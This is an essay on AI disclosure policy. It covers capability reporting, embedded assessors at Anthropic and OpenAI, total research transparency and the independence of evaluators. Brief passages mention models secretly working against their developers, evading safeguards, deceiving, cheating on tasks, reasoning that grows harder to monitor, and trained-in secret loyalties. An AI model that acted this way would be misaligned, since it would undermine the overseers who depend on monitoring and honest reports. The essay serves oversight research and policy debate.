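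The events of 2026 suggest that who needs to see a warning depends on what action the government would take. A private warning was enough to shut down Fable because a few officials could make the decision by themselves. Passing a law requires hundreds of legislators to agree, and they are unlikely to do so based on secret information that most of them haven't seen. Governments therefore need confidential reports to officials with clear powers to act quickly in an emergency, but much of the information must be public if they want to pass new laws.

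Public knowledge of a danger doesn't settle how to respond to it. The Hugging Face break-in came close to being a fire alarm for hacking by AI, because it was on the news everywhere and OpenAI admitted its part. Other companies searched their records and legislators wrote bills in response, but nearly five months later Congress had not agreed on one. People leave a burning building quickly because the exits are already marked and they have practised leaving. Legislators would have to prepare for an AI alarm in a similar way, by agreeing beforehand which published figures would trigger which powers.

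## What disclosure costs and which forms have been proposed

Legislators can agree on which published figures should trigger which powers only if companies publish the figures, and doing so has drawbacks. The fourth premise is that the benefits of better information outweigh these drawbacks. Whether they do depends a great deal on what companies disclose and to whom. A company that announces what a model can do gives away much less than one that explains how it trained the model.

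### Five forms of disclosure

| Form | Who learns what | How soon | Main cost | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | The public learns what the company chooses to tell | When the company chooses | Some staff time | Little, unless outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Confidential reports to government | Officials learn facts too sensitive to publish | Days for incidents, months for routine summaries | The public can't judge the response | Officials, if they have the staff |
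| Outside assessors | A few specialists see a lot, and the public usually gets an edited report | Months later for periodic reviews; embedded assessors can see problems as they arise | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Assessors can test the company's claims |
| Mandatory public reporting | Everyone learns what the law lists | By the legal deadline | Compliance work, and rivals read the reports too | Penalties, if somebody detects false statements |
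| Total research transparency | Everyone sees nearly all the research | Almost at once | Trade secrets and any national lead | Anyone can check |

A government can combine several forms of disclosure. CSET suggests that companies publish how they intend their models to behave, evidence that they follow their own safety frameworks, and who has access to abilities such as hacking and military strategy. Companies could report new capabilities and harmful incidents to a government body first, because they fear that public reports would help competitors and damage their reputations. That body might pass a report of improved hacking ability to the Department of Homeland Security, which could start strengthening defences. CSET also sees a case for officials staying vague about the best models for a while, though it warns that too much secrecy would cause mistrust abroad.

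This division makes sense for a specific weakness that an attacker could exploit, but less for the share of a company's research that AI does. That figure would be of little use to an attacker, and legislators need to know that their colleagues have seen it.

### Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures

In 2024, in their article for the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball and Kokotajlo looked for measures that people who disagreed about regulation could still support. They proposed four, which companies could adopt voluntarily or legislators could require:

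- When a company first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines it, the company tells the public. It doesn't have to explain how it achieved this.
- The company publishes the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its *safety case*, meaning its argument that the models will follow those principles, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It may remove trade secrets, and no regulator has to approve the argument.
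- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

A federal body could announce a new capability without naming the company, though with so few candidates, people could probably guess which one it was. Timing is a bigger weakness. For GPT-6 Astra, a duty to disclose that began once OpenAI had confirmed the capability would have given the public two days' notice instead of 27, so the duty would work better if it began as soon as a company could no longer rule the capability out.

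Publishing a model's intended principles is evidently feasible, since OpenAI and Anthropic already do it. It lets users tell whether strange behaviour is deliberate, and lets outsiders point out mistakes in the principles. But a company's intentions are poor evidence of what its model does, which is why Ball and Kokotajlo also want safety cases. If the company has removed crucial evidence from a safety case, readers can't judge whether the argument works, so someone independent has to see the full version.

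### Assessors inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in frontier AI and promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same there, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They could then discover problems that nobody would have thought to include in a questionnaire. The main limitation of METR's pilot was that it could miss such problems.

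Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work, 33 days after the pledge. None of the legislatures discussed earlier moved nearly as fast. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, and it can remove only material in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they were.

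These terms are much better than those of the pilot, in which companies could remove any confidential information about themselves. But the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so it may again miss ideas that a wider discussion would have produced. Most other assessors get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

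OpenAI took about twice as long and offered less. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
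- METR will study the models' behaviour and the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own behavioural tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics replied that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

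Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself described METR's assignment as less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, is more generous in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the pledge.

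Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. That could improve the tests considerably. But the programme has an important gap for early warning, because none of its four assignments is mainly about how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI or how fast that research is going.

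Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is sensible for a security flaw. But if assessors found that research was accelerating, there would be nothing to fix, and the wait would use up lead time. An arrangement meant to give early warning should therefore let assessors tell officials immediately, even if the public report comes later.

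### Publishing nearly everything

The AI Futures Project goes much further in AI 2040, its scenario for how the United States and China could regulate frontier AI together. It recommends *total research transparency*, under which frontier projects would publish almost all their algorithms, code and experiments immediately. The models' trained parameters and some of the training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing power inside the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models, as the companies' own researchers do.

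To make it harder to steal a model, the project would limit the information leaving these centres to about one megabyte per second, auction that capacity, and publish a copy of everything that left. Someone who bought all the capacity would need about 12 days to extract a one-terabyte model. Anyone could see the traffic, though a clever thief might disguise it.

Cotra supports the idea in Planned Obsolescence, partly because it would free outside scientists from the restrictions she faced in METR's pilot. Regulators could also write simpler rules, because researchers at rival companies would notice if a company broke the spirit of a vague rule and would have good reason to object. A company would find it harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armed forces might rely on.

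The AI Futures Project also argues that a company might develop a method that makes its models more capable but their reasoning unreadable to people, because it fears that a rival will do so first. If everyone could see and copy the method at once, the project argues, the company would gain little from it and would know that no rival was working on it in secret.

The project makes very rough guesses, admittedly without security expertise, about how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects. It estimates 67% under total research transparency, 47% if American and Chinese auditors worked inside the data centres and released edited reports, and 14% if neither researchers nor auditors could leave or communicate with the outside. If these guesses are about right, nearly half of the progress would leak despite secrecy unless researchers lived under something like house arrest, because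 they can remember good ideas and take them home.

The project accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. That judgement is plausible if both countries can inspect each other's data centres. Without an inspection deal, publishing the research would give rivals better methods that they would be free to use. The project acknowledges that complete openness could also discourage companies from running safety experiments that might embarrass them.

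Cotra doesn't expect total transparency. It would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, and sees METR's job as developing a prototype of it. She thinks such a system can achieve a lot, but that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the most powerful AI systems.

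### The costs and how to limit them

Reports can reveal trade secrets even when they leave out training methods. For example, a rival could learn a good deal from how a company divides its computing power between experiments and running AI researchers, which is also one of the figures economists most want. A company could show such figures to officials or assessors, who would publish only their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) supports using assessors partly because some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models even from METR, because METR's staff may also work with other companies.

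Theft by foreign states is a more serious concern, but refusing to disclose anything would not prevent it. CSET says the leading American models are already vulnerable to theft by China, and that protecting them against states could take years. Six assessors using a company's own computers add little to the risk its employees already pose. A government archive of every company's secrets would be much more dangerous, because spies would have to break into only one place. Officials could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive records at the companies and taking away only their notes.

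News of rapid progress might also make rivals hurry. Kokotajlo thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, which is probably true of the leading companies. It's less clear for a government that hasn't yet committed much money to AI. Such a government might react strongly to official confirmation that AI was doing most of an American company's research. But secrecy can also speed up a race, because people who don't know how far ahead a rival is may assume the worst.

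Compliance should be cheap for the largest companies. Suppose reporting takes 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, or $10 million in total. That would be 2% of revenue for a company at California's threshold of $500 million, but only 0.05% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Delay could cost much more. According to AEF-1, a standard several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Waiting four weeks before every release would be expensive, but embedded assessors could avoid much of the wait by starting during training.

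Cutting an evaluation short saves the company time but can give the public false reassurance. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Saying only that independent experts had tested Astra would have been true but misleading. SecureBio avoided misleading the public by disclosing how little time it had and that it had narrowed its work. Such disclosures cost almost nothing, so any reporting law could require them.

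Even unlimited time would not make the tests conclusive. Researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in ordinary use. Still, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task when they cheat on it. A good report should include limited findings like this one without presenting them as proof that a model is safe.

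Keeping an assessment secret avoids some of these drawbacks but leaves the public unable to judge it. In Homeland Security Newswire, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the White House's testing scheme on these grounds. He says the public won't know which companies the scheme covers, what the criteria are or who the government's "trusted partners" are. People may then suspect favouritism when officials approve a model, or a grudge when they block one. He accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no reason to hide the definitions and criteria.

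He concludes that a scheme that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. That goes too far, since secret tests could still find a dangerous flaw that the developer then fixes. But he's right that such tests can't give the public much reason to trust a model. Publishing the criteria and the list of participants would largely meet his objection without revealing trade secrets.

### Who the assessors depend on

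Assessors have much more money than they did two years ago. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026. METR's six months of commitments equal about 0.01% of that amount.

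This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because much of the $725 billion will pay for data centres that also do ordinary work, and an auditor doesn't need to spend as much as its client. Even so, METR's capacity is small because it has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and more funding can't quickly increase the number of people with the right skills.

Limited staff and access constrained the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first allowed two METR staff and a researcher from another group two days on site, then invited them back, for a total of six days. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.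 More human analysts and more time on site would both have helped, but only OpenAI could grant more time.

The largest sums come from companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation, or about $400 million a year between them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it thinks governments or a common pool should provide the money in the long term. NPR notes that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses.

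Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about this sort of relationship. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while also auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Nothing suggests that Accenture will behave in the same way, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it did.

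Refusing fees makes METR more independent, but not fully independent. METR says it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and that this would change only if a law required outside evaluations and specified how extensive they must be.

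Licensing could also help. The nonprofit Fathom has proposed that a government license independent verifiers to check whether companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" their work. Fathom helped draft parts of the FRONTIER Act, which includes such verifiers. In September, California's governor signed two laws that set up a framework for them and a register of AI auditors.

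A licensed verifier could lose its licence for careless work, but the company it checks may still choose and pay it. A compulsory levy would reduce that dependence, because a public body could use the money to choose and pay the verifiers. For example, a levy of 0.1% on $725 billion of capital spending would raise $725 million, more than 50 times the contributions METR received in 2024.

Assessors also need employees who will talk to them, and such employees became harder to find at OpenAI in October. On the 1st, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

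Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that AI agents' thinking was becoming harder to monitor. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

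OpenAI rejects this account. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says an investigation found a breach going beyond what the three described in their open letter. It also says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it remains committed to outside assessors. OpenAI did not describe the breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly if they had been talking to someone else.

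Whichever account of the dismissals is true, they could make other employees less candid. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A clear written rule about what staff may tell assessors would help in either case. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues comes close to such a rule. OpenAI's list of approved employees is also clear, but it leaves out people who may know about a problem. Whistleblower laws of the kind Ball and Kokotajlo support might not protect an employee who answers an assessor's routine question, because they cover people who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

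### What else the money could buy

A government could instead spend the money on defences that are useful whatever AI companies are building, such as repairing hospital software or improving its own systems for detecting intruders. CSET recommends other inexpensive measures, such as having intelligence agencies share what they know about hackers with AI companies and help those companies protect their models from theft. It also recommends that research agencies study how to stop out-of-control AI agents. Many of CSET's proposals need no new law.

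Funding assessors takes little money away from these defences at present. METR's $71 million, split among 5,000 hospitals, would give each $14,200, which would not replace many old computer systems. The money that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend isn't available to hospitals. Skilled people are harder to share. Someone who can measure a model's hacking ability could instead be finding weaknesses in a power company's network, and a small government testing team can't do both jobs well. Legislators' time is also limited, so a long dispute over audits could delay a simpler bill to fund repairs.

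Information about new models can sometimes make defences more effective. If assessors learn that a model is particularly good at breaking into one kind of industrial equipment, officials can tell the operators to fix that equipment first. But officials already know, without an inspector inside OpenAI, that hospitals should install overdue software updates. A government that is mainly worried about cyberattacks and can afford only one programme should therefore start with the repairs.

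An intelligence explosion is different, because no software update would protect the public from a company whose research had suddenly become ten times faster. A government would first have to find out it was happening, and the best evidence would be inside the company.
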